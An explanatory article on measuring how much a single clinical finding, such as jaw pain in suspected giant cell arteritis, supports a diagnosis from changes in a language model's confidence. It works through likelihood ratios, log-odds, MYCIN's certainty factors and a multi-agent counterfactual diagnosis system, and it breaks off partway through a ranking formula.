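# Measuring how much a single clinical finding supports a diagnosis from changes in a model's confidence

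## What a change in confidence is meant to measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a description of a patient and assign a probability to a diagnosis. To find out which parts of the description a diagnosis depends on, researchers often remove one piece of information, ask the model again, and treat the change in probability as the weight of that information. These weights are easiest to understand when compared with the arithmetic doctors have long used to weigh evidence.

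A 74-year-old woman has had headaches for three weeks. Her jaw aches when she chews and stops aching when she rests it. Her doctor suspects giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness if it is treated late. Treatment means taking high-dose steroids for a year or more, with serious side effects, so she could be harmed by either a missed diagnosis or a wrong one. How much does the jaw pain support the diagnosis?

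### The clinician's arithmetic

The aching jaw is a *finding*, a single piece of clinical information. A finding can be a symptom, a sign, an item of history or a test result, and it can be present or absent. Giant cell arteritis is on the woman's *differential diagnosis*, the list of diseases that could explain her condition. A question can count as a test, so the probability the doctor gives the disease before asking about the jaw is the *pre-test probability*, and the probability after hearing the answer is the *post-test probability*.

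*Diagnostic Accuracy of Symptoms, Physical Signs, and Laboratory Tests* (van der Geest, Sandovici and colleagues, 2020) pooled 68 studies of patients with suspected giant cell arteritis. Of the 14,037 patients, 30.5% had the disease, which gives a starting figure of about 30%. Jaw pain on chewing occurred in 37.5% of the patients with the disease and in about 7.7% of those without it. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which was 4.90 in the pooled analysis. The absence of jaw pain counts against the disease, so its likelihood ratio is below one, at 0.68.

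A likelihood ratio multiplies odds, not probabilities. The odds of a disease with probability p are p/(1−p). Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) explain the conversion to eye doctors in *Likelihood ratios*, and the same steps work here. A probability of 30% is odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4.90 gives odds of 2.10, which is a probability of 2.10/3.10, or 68%. If the woman's jaw had been fine, the odds would have fallen to 0.29 and the probability to 23%.

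Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(likelihood ratio)

For the woman, that is −0.85 + 1.59 = 0.74. The added term is called the *weight of evidence*. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878. In the paper's example, a fever roughly doubles the odds of flu, so its weight is about ln 2. That number doesn't measure how common flu is, so the doctor has to supply the starting probability separately.

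That starting probability depends a good deal on which patients a clinic sees. *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) extends LIRICAL, a program that ranks rare genetic diseases by combining the likelihood ratios of a patient's findings. The original version started all 8,297 diseases in its database at the same probability, about 0.012%. The extension lets a doctor raise the starting probability of a whole group of diseases, as a clinic for skeletal disorders would want to do. In simulations built from 787 published cases, the correct diagnosis moved up the ranking with this change. A program like this keeps the starting probability and the weight of each finding as separate numbers that anyone can look up. A language model has no table of these numbers, so researchers have to infer the weights by changing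 the case and watching how the answer changes.

### The procedure, step by step

Studies differ in the details, but the basic procedure has six steps.

1. Split the case description into findings.
2. Fix one candidate diagnosis, which stays the same throughout.
3. Give the model the full case and record its probability for that diagnosis.
4. Edit one finding, or one group of findings, and leave everything else alone.
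5. Give the model the edited case, with the question in the same words, and record its probability for the same diagnosis.
6. Compare the two.

The usual comparison subtracts the model's probability on the edited case from its probability on the full case, which gives the *probability drop*. Subtracting the log-odds instead gives the *log-odds change*. A model that reasoned exactly as Parikh and colleagues recommend would go from 68% to 30% when the jaw pain was removed from the woman's record. Its probability drop would be 38 points, and its log-odds change would be 1.59, the natural logarithm of the published likelihood ratio of 4.90. Unlike the log-odds change, the probability drop depends on the starting probability, a problem the next section discusses.

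Even the log-odds change is a weight *given the rest of the case*. The other findings stay in the text for both questions, so the comparison measures what the jaw pain adds for someone who already knows about the headache. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues have a formula for this conditional version, in which c stands for everything else known about the patient:

weight of finding f, given c = ln [ P(f | disease, c) / P(f | no disease, c) ]

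If two findings carry much the same information, removing only one of them will change the model's confidence only a little. The same finding can therefore have different weights in different patients.

The same approach is used outside medicine and with models other than language models. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods for explaining machine-learning models in a single framework. Each method simulates removing an input and requires choosing how to remove it, which model output to measure, and how to turn the changes in that output into a score. The simplest scores come from removing inputs one at a time. Others, such as the Shapley value, average an input's effect over many combinations of the remaining inputs, which requires far more queries. In the medical studies, the output measured is usually some form of probability for a diagnosis. For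 instance, *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares the log probability of a baseline diagnosis before and after an edit to a group of findings.

### Getting a probability out of a model

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are different from the probability that a patient has a disease, and researchers have four common methods (*read-outs*) for deriving a disease probability from them. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn of the difference in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*: "next-word probability is not ...".

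The easiest measure of a model's confidence to define is the probability of an option letter. The researcher lists several diagnoses as A, B, C and so on, asks the model for a letter, and records the probability of the candidate diagnosis's letter. This probability depends on which diagnoses are listed. If the true disease is missing, the model still divides the probability among the listed diagnoses.

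Without a list, the researcher can score the diagnosis's name as a string of tokens. The probability of the string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the case and the tokens before it. Longer names therefore tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a two-token name scores 0.64 and a five-token name 0.33. Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens removes this penalty, but the resulting scores for rival diagnoses no longer add up to one, so p/(1−p) is no longer the odds of the diagnosis.

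Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tried this kind of averaging on 392 published cases, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score diagnoses that other models had proposed. Their measure, perplexity, is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a lower score means the wording is more predictable to the model. In one case of pancreatic cancer that had spread, the report's own wording of the diagnosis scored 12.2, while a shorter wording that physicians also accepted scored 9.0. Correct diagnoses scored lower than the average wrong diagnosis on the same list about nine times in ten, but lower than the lowest-scoring wrong one only about a quarter of the time. The team therefore interprets a low score as predictability under the scoring model,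 not as direct evidence of clinical fit.

Synonyms cause a different distortion. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that different names for the same thing compete for a fixed total of probability. "Bathtub" takes probability from "whirlpool bath" even when both would be right. Suppose a model says "giant cell arteritis" two thirds of the time and its synonym "temporal arteritis" the rest, whatever the case. If its confidence in the diagnosis falls from 68% to 30%, the probability of the string "giant cell arteritis" falls from 45% to 20%. The measured drop is 25 points instead of 38, and the change in log-odds is 1.2 instead of 1.6, although the underlying change is the same.

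Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to divide the probability of each answer by its probability after a short neutral prompt, which cancels a fixed preference for one wording. This helped on most of their datasets. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that synonyms can't change which answer wins if the probability on strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Accuracy is then unaffected by synonyms, but a score based on the size of the probability can still be wrong even when the top answer is right.

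Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, collected both token probabilities and stated confidences for the same answers. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination and asked each for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The stated confidences were multiples of five, mostly above 80, whether or not the answer was correct. Such coarse percentages will often stay the same when a finding with a modest weight is removed.

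Bentegeac and colleagues tested how well each number separated right answers from wrong ones. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The letter's token probability reached 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model, and the stated confidence 0.51 to 0.70. A high AUROC is not enough to make a drop in probability meaningful, because halving every probability would halve every drop without changing the AUROC. The probabilities also need *calibration*, which *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a match between stated confidence and the true likelihood of being correct. For example, among cases where the model answers 70%, about 70% should turn out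 to have the disease. A later section covers how well calibrated models are.

The remaining read-out is how often the model gives the candidate diagnosis when the researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) measures confidence in clinical problems from the agreement among repeated answers. Counting is slow and noisy. With 20 answers per case and a true frequency near one half, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for each frequency and about 16 for the difference between two cases, so the researcher could not reliably distinguish a real drop of 10 points from sampling noise.

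Option letters and token strings both require the model's token probabilities, which have become harder to get for commercial models. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for this reason in 2024. Microsoft says its Azure service doesn't support log probabilities for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message indicating the same restriction in OpenAI's own interface. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer posting as J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Models with downloadable weights still allow all four read-outs, but for many of the strongest closed models, researchers can use only stated percentages and repeated answers.

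### Remove, negate, or mark as unknown

How the finding is edited matters as much as how the model's confidence is read out. *Removing* the jaw pain means deleting the sentence about it. *Negating* it means writing that her jaw doesn't ache when she chews. *Marking it as unknown* means writing that nobody asked about her jaw.

Removing a finding compares its presence with not knowing whether it is present, while negating it compares its presence with its absence. Using the published likelihood ratios, an ideal reasoner would lower the woman's probability of disease from 68% to 30% if mention of jaw pain is removed, and to 23% if jaw pain is negated, because its absence is itself mild evidence against the disease. The drop is 38 points for removal and 45 for negation, and the log-odds changes are 1.59 and 1.97. Two research groups could therefore report different figures for the same finding,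 patient and model, and both would be correct.

It is hard, though, to tell a model that a finding is unknown. Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove an input consistently with the rules of probability is to average the model's output over the values that input might have taken, given the other inputs. In the pooled studies, roughly one suspected patient in six had jaw pain, and weighting 68% and 23% accordingly recovers about 30%. Deleting a sentence is not guaranteed to produce that average. Case descriptions tend to include whatever matters, so a model may treat the omission of jaw pain as a sign that the patient had none, which makes the deletion a weak negation. Writing "not assessed" rules out that reading, but the added sentence may draw attention to the symptom it was supposed to neutralise.

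Deleting the first mention of jaw pain leaves the information in place if the record also mentions a biopsy "in view of the jaw pain". *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) allows several small edits for one finding so that repeated mentions and directly conflicting statements change together.

### Three questions behind one number

Suppose a researcher carefully does all this and finds that removing the headache from the woman's record lowers the probability a model gives the diagnosis by 25 points. What has the researcher learned?

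A change in confidence shows at least that the model's answer depended on the headache in this case, with this wording and this edit. Removal methods measure this dependence directly, and it exists whether or not the headache should have affected the answer. This may be all that someone looking for a model's mistakes needs to know.

A doctor is more likely to want to know what the evidence supports, which only data from patients can show. In the analysis by van der Geest and colleagues, headache has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, so it should raise a 30% probability to about 36%. A 25-point drop in the model's confidence would mean that it relies on headache far more than those data justify. This comparison also has limits. All these patients were already suspected of having the disease, perhaps often because of a headache, and a symptom that nearly every patient shares does little to distinguish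 those who have the disease from those who don't. In some of the studies, the symptoms also contributed to the final diagnosis, which can make a symptom look more informative than it is.

How much weight a clinician would give a finding is a separate question. Doctors regard headache as a key symptom of giant cell arteritis, as van der Geest and colleagues note, and patients without it can wait longer for a diagnosis. A model with a 25-point drop in confidence might therefore agree quite well with a practising doctor but poorly with the pooled data, and the first kind of agreement is easy to mistake for the second. Later sections test the scores in each of these respects, using experiments that edit cases to see what affects a model's confidence, comparisons with clinical scoring rules and patient outcomes, and probability estimates from models and clinicians for the same cases.

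## Why the same finding can produce a large or a tiny probability drop

Removing the jaw pain from the woman's record lowers an ideal reasoner's confidence in giant cell arteritis from 68% to 30%, a drop of 38 points. With the same likelihood ratio of 4.90, the drop would be much smaller if the rest of her record made the disease either very likely or very unlikely. If the rest of the record put the probability at 90%, removing the jaw pain would lower confidence from 98% to 90%, a drop of 8 points. If it put the probability at 2%, confidence would fall from 9% to 2%, a drop of 7 points.

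The table shows the effect of adding a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10, which is strong by clinical standards, to five cases that differ only in their starting probability.

| Pre-test probability | Post-test probability | Rise in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 points | 2.30 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 points | 2.30 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 points | 2.30 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 8.9 points | 2.30 |
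| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 2.30 |

Removing a finding reverses the change shown in the table. The model's probability for the full case is the post-test probability, and its probability for the edited case is the pre-test probability. A model that drops from 99.9% to 99% when a finding is removed has given it the same weight as a model that drops from 91% to 50%, because both drops divide the odds by about ten. A finding with this weight changes the probability only slightly when the pre-test probability is very low, because ten times a very small chance is still small, or very high, because the probability has almost no room left to rise.

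A finding can raise the probability of a disease and still leave it low. The patient in the first row has a finding with a positive likelihood ratio of 10 but only a 9% chance of having the disease. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, a paper on diagnostic tests, gives the correct formula for post-test probability but mistakenly states that a positive likelihood ratio above 1 makes the disease more likely than a coin toss.

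### The largest possible drop

For any likelihood ratio there is one starting probability at which the finding makes the most difference. Write L for the likelihood ratio and o for the pre-test odds. The rise in probability is then

rise = Lo/(1+Lo) − o/(1+o) = (L−1) / (1/o + Lo + 1 + L)

Only two terms in the last denominator, 1/o and Lo, depend on the starting point. Their product is always L, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at o = 1/√L. The denominator is then (√L+1)², and the rise reaches its maximum:

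largest rise = (√L−1)/(√L+1)

The change is largest when the starting probability is 1/(1+√L), and the finding then moves the probability to the same distance on the other side of 50%. A ratio of 10 can add at most 52 points, from 24% to 76%. Jaw pain, with a ratio of 4.90, can add at most 38 points, from 31% to 69%. The woman's starting probability of 30% is almost exactly where jaw pain changes the probability most.

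The formula can also be used in reverse to find the smallest likelihood ratio that could produce a given drop. A drop of d, written as a fraction, requires a ratio of at least ((1+d)/(1−d))². In the previous section, removing the headache lowered the model's probability by 25 points, so the model's ratio for headache must have been at least 2.8, whatever the starting probability. Headache's published ratio of 1.33 can never move a probability by more than about 7 points. A large drop is therefore good evidence that a model relies heavily on a finding. The size of a drop doesn't set an upper limit on the ratio, however. A one-point drop could come from a ratio of 1.04 if the probability starts near 50%, or from a ratio of 100 if it starts near 100%, so a small drop is poor evidence that the model doesn't rely heavily on the finding.

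In 2002 the physician Steven McGee published a bedside rule for estimating the change in probability without using odds. A likelihood ratio of 2 adds about 15 percentage points, a ratio of 5 adds 30, and a ratio of 10 adds 45. Ratios of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10 subtract the same amounts. The rule works because the curve relating log-odds to probability is fairly straight in the middle. Between 10% and 90%, the probability rises by an average of 18 percentage points per unit of log-odds, which gives increases of 13, 29 and 42 points for ratios of 2, 5 and 10.

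McGee accepts that the rule is inaccurate below 10% and above 90%, but argues that doctors are usually certain enough at those extremes to stop testing. Even between 10% and 90%, the rule's estimates need a cap at 100%, since a likelihood ratio of 10 adds only 18 points to a probability of 80%. McGee's argument is harder to apply to language models, because most of the confidences that Bentegeac and colleagues collected were above 80%, where a strong finding and a moderate one can produce nearly the same small drop.

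### Weight of evidence

The last column of the table stays the same because a finding adds only the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds. The statistician I. J. Good argued for measuring evidence this way in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), starting from two requirements. The weight of a piece of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The final probability should then depend only on that weight and the initial probability. It follows that the weight must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. If the weights of successive pieces of evidence must also add up, the weight must be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, apart from the choice of unit.

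Turing measured the weight of a finding in *bans*, the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 weighs one ban. A tenth of a ban, or deciban, multiplies the odds by about 5/4. I. J. Good thought this was about the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive. One deciban raises a probability of 50% to 56%, but raises a probability of 99% only to 99.2%.

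For two findings f and g, the additive rule is

weight of f and g together = weight of f + weight of g, given f

Suppose a patient has a 10% starting probability of disease and three findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose also that the findings are independent both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. Together, the findings raise the probability to 99.1%. Removing any one lowers it to 91.7%, a drop of about 7 points. The three drops add up to only 22 points, although the findings together raised the probability by 89 points.

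If the researcher instead removes the findings one after another without putting them back, the drops are 7, 39 and 43 points. These add up to 89, but the finding removed first seems to matter far less than the one removed last. Each removal lowers the log-odds by 2.30, whatever the order. None of the findings in this example duplicates another, so the small drops occur only because the other findings have already pushed the probability close to 100%.

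Keeping the starting point separate from the evidence also makes an explanation easier to check. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) object that explanations giving only a final probability mix the base rate with the evidence. In their example, a classifier predicts that a breast tumour is malignant. The starting log-odds count slightly against that prediction, as do the radius and area measured in the tissue image, but concavity and compactness outweigh all three. Someone who saw only the final probability could not tell whether it came from strong evidence or a high base rate.

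### What removal measures

To see which likelihood ratio a removal experiment recovers, write D for the disease, f for the finding and c for everything else in the record. Bayes' rule gives

odds(D, given f and c) = odds(D, given c) × P(f | D, c) / P(f | no D, c)

The left side is the odds on the full case, and the first term on the right is the odds on the edited case. The log-odds change is therefore the logarithm of the last fraction, which is the conditional weight from the previous section. The starting probability cancels, but the fraction still depends on c, so it is the likelihood ratio among patients whose records otherwise resemble this one. Textbooks usually give the ratio for a whole group of patients, which can be very different.

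The rest of the record can change how strongly jaw pain supports giant cell arteritis, as some invented figures for the alternative diagnoses show. Suppose that, among suspected patients who turn out not to have the disease, 90% have an ordinary headache disorder and 10% have a jaw-joint disorder. If 3% of the first group and 50% of the second have pain on chewing, the overall rate of jaw pain without the disease is 7.7%, as in the pooled studies. Now suppose the record also mentions a clicking jaw, which makes the two alternatives equally likely. The rate of jaw pain without giant cell arteritis rises to 26.5%. If the rate with the disease stays at 37.5%, the likelihood ratio falls from 4.9 to 1.4. If the rest of the record still gives a probability of 30%, removing the jaw pain would lower the probability by 8 points instead of 38. A model that showed this smaller drop would be right, even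 though it disagreed with the textbook likelihood ratio.

Lenders have the same problem with credit records. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) give the example of applicants whose estimated risk of default rises from 10% to 20% when information about their revolving credit, such as credit cards, is included. This multiplies the odds of default by 2.25, a weight of 0.81. A 10-point rise from 50% to 60% would multiply them by only 1.5, a weight of 0.41. They also built a simulation in which the age of a credit file counts for or against an applicant depending on how much of the available credit is in use. The weight so changes sign between applicants, and a single figure for the whole population often misses the effect.

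These conditional weights don't have to add up to the total. In another of their examples, the risk depends only on whether two characteristics differ, and each characteristic is as random as a coin toss. Neither is informative alone, but once one is known, the other supplies all the evidence. Removing each in turn therefore gives two weights that add up to twice the true total. Duplicate findings have the opposite effect, which a later section covers.

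All this assumes that the model treats a deleted finding as unknown, which ideally means averaging over the values it might have taken. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this average must be taken over probabilities, not log-odds. If two equally likely values of a characteristic give log-odds of 0 and 4, averaging the log-odds gives 2, which is a probability of 88%. Averaging the probabilities themselves, 50% and 98%, gives only 74%, which is a log-odds of 1.05. A researcher who estimates the effect of an unknown finding by combining a model's answers for "present" and "absent" can therefore make a large error by averaging the log-odds.

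### Why negation gives a larger number

When a researcher negates a finding, the odds on the full case contain the positive likelihood ratio, LR+, and the odds on the edited case contain the negative one, LR−. Subtracting the log-odds gives

log-odds change under negation = ln(LR+) − ln(LR−) = ln(LR+/LR−)

*wofe in class example* (2020), a teaching example that applies the same arithmetic to maps, calls this difference the *contrast*. If the presence of a finding favours a disease, its absence must count against the disease, so LR− is below 1 and the contrast is always larger than the weight from removal. How much larger depends on the finding's *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease who have the finding.

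Two findings can have the same positive ratio of 10 but different negative ratios. Suppose the first occurs in 20% of patients with the disease and 2% of those without it. Most patients with the disease lack this finding, so its absence is weak evidence against the disease, and its negative ratio is 0.82. The second occurs in 90% of patients with the disease and 9% of those without it, which gives a negative ratio of 0.11. Removing either finding changes the log-odds by 2.30, but negating the first changes them by 2.51 and negating the second by 4.51. Ranking findings by negation will therefore favour common symptoms of a disease over rare ones that support the diagnosis just as strongly when present.

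A researcher who makes both edits can check the model's answers against each other. If the model is consistent, the two ratios determine how often it implicitly expects the finding:

P(f | no D, c) = (1 − LR−)/(LR+ − LR−)

Multiplying the result by LR+ gives the frequency among patients with the disease. For jaw pain, the published ratios of 4.90 and 0.68 give frequencies of 7.6% in patients without the disease and 37% in patients with it, very close to the rates in the pooled studies. Ratios from a model could give frequencies that clinicians would find implausible, or even negative ones, which would suggest that the model is not treating the deleted sentence as missing information.

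### MYCIN and the room left above

The problem of the starting point arose in medical AI in the 1970s with MYCIN, a Stanford program that helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection. It used rules such as "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". Each rule had a *certainty factor* between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the hypothesis. Shortliffe (1976) described the certainty-factor model, and many other AI researchers adopted it.

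Shortliffe and a colleague, Bruce Buchanan, defined the certainty factor by dividing the rise in probability by the room left above it:

certainty factor = (post-test − pre-test) / (1 − pre-test)

One measure divides a rise in probability by the remaining distance to certainty, and a fall by the pre-test probability. A rise from 90% to 95% scores 0.5, the same as a rise from 50% to 75%, because each covers half the remaining distance. This seems to be the right adjustment for the bottom rows of the table.

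For the finding with a likelihood ratio of 10, the five rows score 0.08, 0.47, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90. Dividing by the room above has repaired the top of the scale and left the bottom as it was. A little algebra shows why:

certainty factor = post-test probability × (1 − 1/LR)

For a fixed likelihood ratio, the score follows the post-test probability, so a finding scores low in any patient who remains unlikely to have the disease. A later section presents measurements of this kind of scaling from a model.

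Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, raised a different objection, that MYCIN ranked hypotheses by certainty factors, which measure change in probability. Suppose the evidence raises one disease from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%. The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.75, so the less probable disease ranks higher. The second disease did gain more support, with a likelihood ratio of 16 against 2.25 for the first, but that doesn't make it the more likely diagnosis. Using probability drops to decide which disease a patient probably has would be the same mistake.

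In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986), David Heckerman identified a deeper fault in certainty factors. If a disease has a probability of 40%, a finding with a certainty factor of 0.7 raises it to 82%, and a second finding with a factor of −0.5 then halves it to 41%. Applying the same findings in the other order lowers the probability to 20% and then raises it to 76%. The order decides whether the disease ends up more likely than not, because certainty factors measure a rise as a fraction of the distance to 1 and a fall as a fraction of the distance to 0.

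The fault was in the definition more than in the running program. Shortliffe and Buchanan could not derive exact rules for combining certainty factors from it, so they had MYCIN use approximate ones that avoided the dependence on order. Heckerman therefore worked backwards, asking which measures would meet the requirements that the two had set out, such as independence from order. Every one of them turned out to be a function of the log-odds change. The simplest is

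repaired certainty factor = (LR − 1)/(LR + 1)

The repaired factor stays between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on the starting probability. For a likelihood ratio of 10, it is 0.82 in every row of the table. It is also twice the change in probability that the finding would cause from a starting probability of 50%. An expert can therefore estimate it by imagining that the disease has a 50% probability, estimating the probability after learning of the finding, and doubling the difference. If 0.7 and −0.5 are repaired factors, applying them in either order takes the hypothesis from 40% to 56%.

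However, Heckerman showed that the requirements hold only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This independence generally fails when there are more than two competing diseases. "Not giant cell arteritis" covers several conditions, and each new finding changes which of them is likely, as the clicking jaw did. A conditional weight avoids the assumption, but it applies to only one patient and can't go into a general rule.

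### Difference or ratio

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about how to measure *confirmation*, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. Two possible measures are the difference between the final and initial probabilities and their ratio. Both show whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, but they differ on how much. In the table, the ratio is 9.2 in the first row and 1.8 in the third, whereas the differences are 8 and 41 percentage points. The largest possible ratio also depends on the initial probability. A probability of 90%, for example, can rise by a factor of at most 1.11.

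Good rejected both. He argued against the difference by comparing a shift from 1/2 to 3/4 with one from 3/4 to 1. Each is a gain of 1/4, but the second ends in certainty. Starting from 0.9, the same gain would give an impossible probability of 1.15. Additivity does not rule out the difference, because successive differences also add up to the total, as the drops of 7, 39 and 43 points did. Good's case depends on requiring that the strength of evidence not vary with the initial probability. Someone who wants to know how far a finding changed a belief, rather than how strong the finding is, has no reason to accept that requirement.

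A doctor deciding on treatment may well want the difference. Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease does an amount of good B, and treating one who doesn't does an amount of harm H. At probability p, the expected advantage of treatment is

pB − (1 − p)H = p(B + H) − H

The case for treatment strengthens linearly with the probability of disease, so ten extra percentage points add the same amount wherever they occur. A log-odds change of 2.30 therefore adds about 45 times as much when it raises the probability from 50% to 91% as when it raises it from 99% to 99.9%. Good similarly conceded that "weight of evidence, like money, is not an exact substitute for utility".

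In practice, doctors often decide whether to act by comparing a probability with a threshold. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (2025) uses published likelihood ratios to update the odds in earlier cases of suspected heart attack, then compares the resulting probabilities with action thresholds fixed in advance. With a treatment threshold of 50%, removing the jaw pain would change the decision for the woman with suspected arteritis, because the probability falls from 68% to 30%. A drop from 99% to 80% is also large, but it would not change the decision because both probabilities are above the threshold.

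The difference in probability is also easier to read than a change in log-odds, because it never exceeds 100 percentage points and most people understand percentages. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's sense of confidence follows log-odds, so log-odds may be more intuitive than they seem. But when the researchers interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners about a tool built on weights of evidence, some struggled with the idea of a prior probability, even though most could use the tool.

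### Where log-odds become unreliable

Near 0 and 1, small errors in a probability become large errors in a weight calculated from log-odds. A model that rounds to whole percentages might report 99% for anything between 98.5% and 99.5%, a range of 1.11 in log-odds, which is enough to triple a likelihood ratio. Around 50%, the same rounding covers a range of only 0.04. Coarser rounding makes the errors larger. If a model answers only in multiples of five, its smallest possible step changes the log-odds by 0.75 between 90% and 95%, compared with 0.20 between 50% and 55%.

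The log-odds are infinite at exactly 100%. This can easily happen when confidence is measured by counting answers, because a model may give the same diagnosis all 20 times it is asked. A common remedy is to add half an answer to both the count for the diagnosis and the count against it, which turns 20 out of 20 into odds of 41 and a log-odds of 3.7. The same remedy turns 100 out of 100 into a log-odds of 5.3, so the apparent weight of the finding depends partly on how many times the researcher repeated the question.

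Neither the probability drop nor the log-odds change can recover information lost when the model's probability is read out. Near 0% or 100%, the drop makes a strong finding look negligible, and the log-odds change can make rounding look like strong evidence. If a study publishes only the drop, readers cannot tell whether either has happened. A 10-point drop corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if it runs from 60% to 50%, but about 12 if it runs from 99% to 89%. Publishing both probabilities lets readers calculate either measure and see how close the model was to 0% or 100%.

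Recent work on explaining machine-learning models uses weight of evidence as a benchmark for other methods. In their credit simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov could calculate the true conditional weights, so they could measure the errors of several ways of estimating them. Estimates from the full model's probabilities were more accurate than estimates from separate models fitted with and without a characteristic, provided that the full model was accurate. Weak effects remained hard to distinguish from estimation error.

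Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, apply weight of evidence to LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that score how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Both use random sampling, so the scores can vary between runs. The team treats a claim such as "these two inputs are the relevant ones" as a hypothesis and each run as a test of it. With no prior information, the claim has a probability of 1/4. If nine runs out of ten select those two inputs, its odds rise from 1/3 to 9, a weight of 3.3. If all ten do, the weight is infinite. The team proves that when the claim comes from the method's own average scores, the weight grows without limit as the variation between runs disappears. A method that picked the same wrong inputs every time would also get an infinite weight, so the team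 uses outside knowledge as the hypothesis to test whether an explanation is right.

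## The Counterfactual Probability Gap: editing findings during a simulated case discussion

Medical teachers often ask students how a diagnosis would change if a key symptom were absent. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhiwen You and colleagues gave this exercise to language models. Simulated doctors edit a patient's findings, measure how the model's confidence changes, and use the results to discuss the case. The team calls this measure the *Counterfactual Probability Gap*, where a counterfactual is a what-if version of the case. Their system diagnosed more cases correctly than the alternatives they tried. However, the gap is an unreliable measure of how much a finding supports a diagnosis, mainly because it can subtract the probability of one disease from that of another.

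### The simulated discussion

The doctors are *agents*, which here means one language model given different sets of instructions. A triage agent reads the case and picks up to five specialists from a list of 43. Another agent proposes the three most likely diagnoses, and the final answer must be one of them. Each specialist summarises the case from the viewpoint of its field, edits the case to test the three diagnoses, and selects one of them.

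In later rounds the specialists read a summary of the discussion, answer each other's questions and test more edits. The discussion ends when at least three quarters of them agree. If they never agree, a judge agent chooses. An "independent clinician" agent also takes part, with instructions to ignore the edits and focus on the patient's first symptoms and the order of events.

To test a diagnosis, a specialist picks an *evidence group*, a set of findings that together support the diagnosis, and rewrites the case using one of six edits. The last column of the table, derived from the arithmetic in the previous section, shows what the log-odds change would measure if the model were an ideal reasoner.

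| Edit | Example or description | What the log-odds change would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Delete the finding | The weight of the finding |
| Negate | "Fever present" becomes "no fever" | The weight of its presence minus the weight of its absence |
| Replace | Substitute a different plausible value | The weight of the old value minus the weight of the new one |
| Weaken | "Severe pain" becomes "mild discomfort" | The weight of severe pain minus the weight of mild pain |
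| Intensify | Make the finding more severe | The weight of the original severity minus the weight of the greater one |
| Insert | Add a new plausible finding | The weight of the new finding, with its sign reversed |

Of the six edits, only removing a finding measures how much it supports the diagnosis compared with not knowing about it. A ranking that mixes all six therefore compares different quantities, even if the gap itself is sound.

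The specialist has to copy the rest of the case word for word, and the system discards edited cases that differ too much from the original. It measures similarity by comparing the strings of text and by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning. The string similarity must be at least 0.80, and a weighted combination of the two at least 0.85. These filters limit how much of the text changes, but they don't check that the new case makes medical sense. An edited case that contains "no fever" but still lists a temperature of 39.5°C would pass.

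The system ranks the surviving edits with the formula

score = w₁ × max(gap, w₂ × shift) + w₃ × similarity

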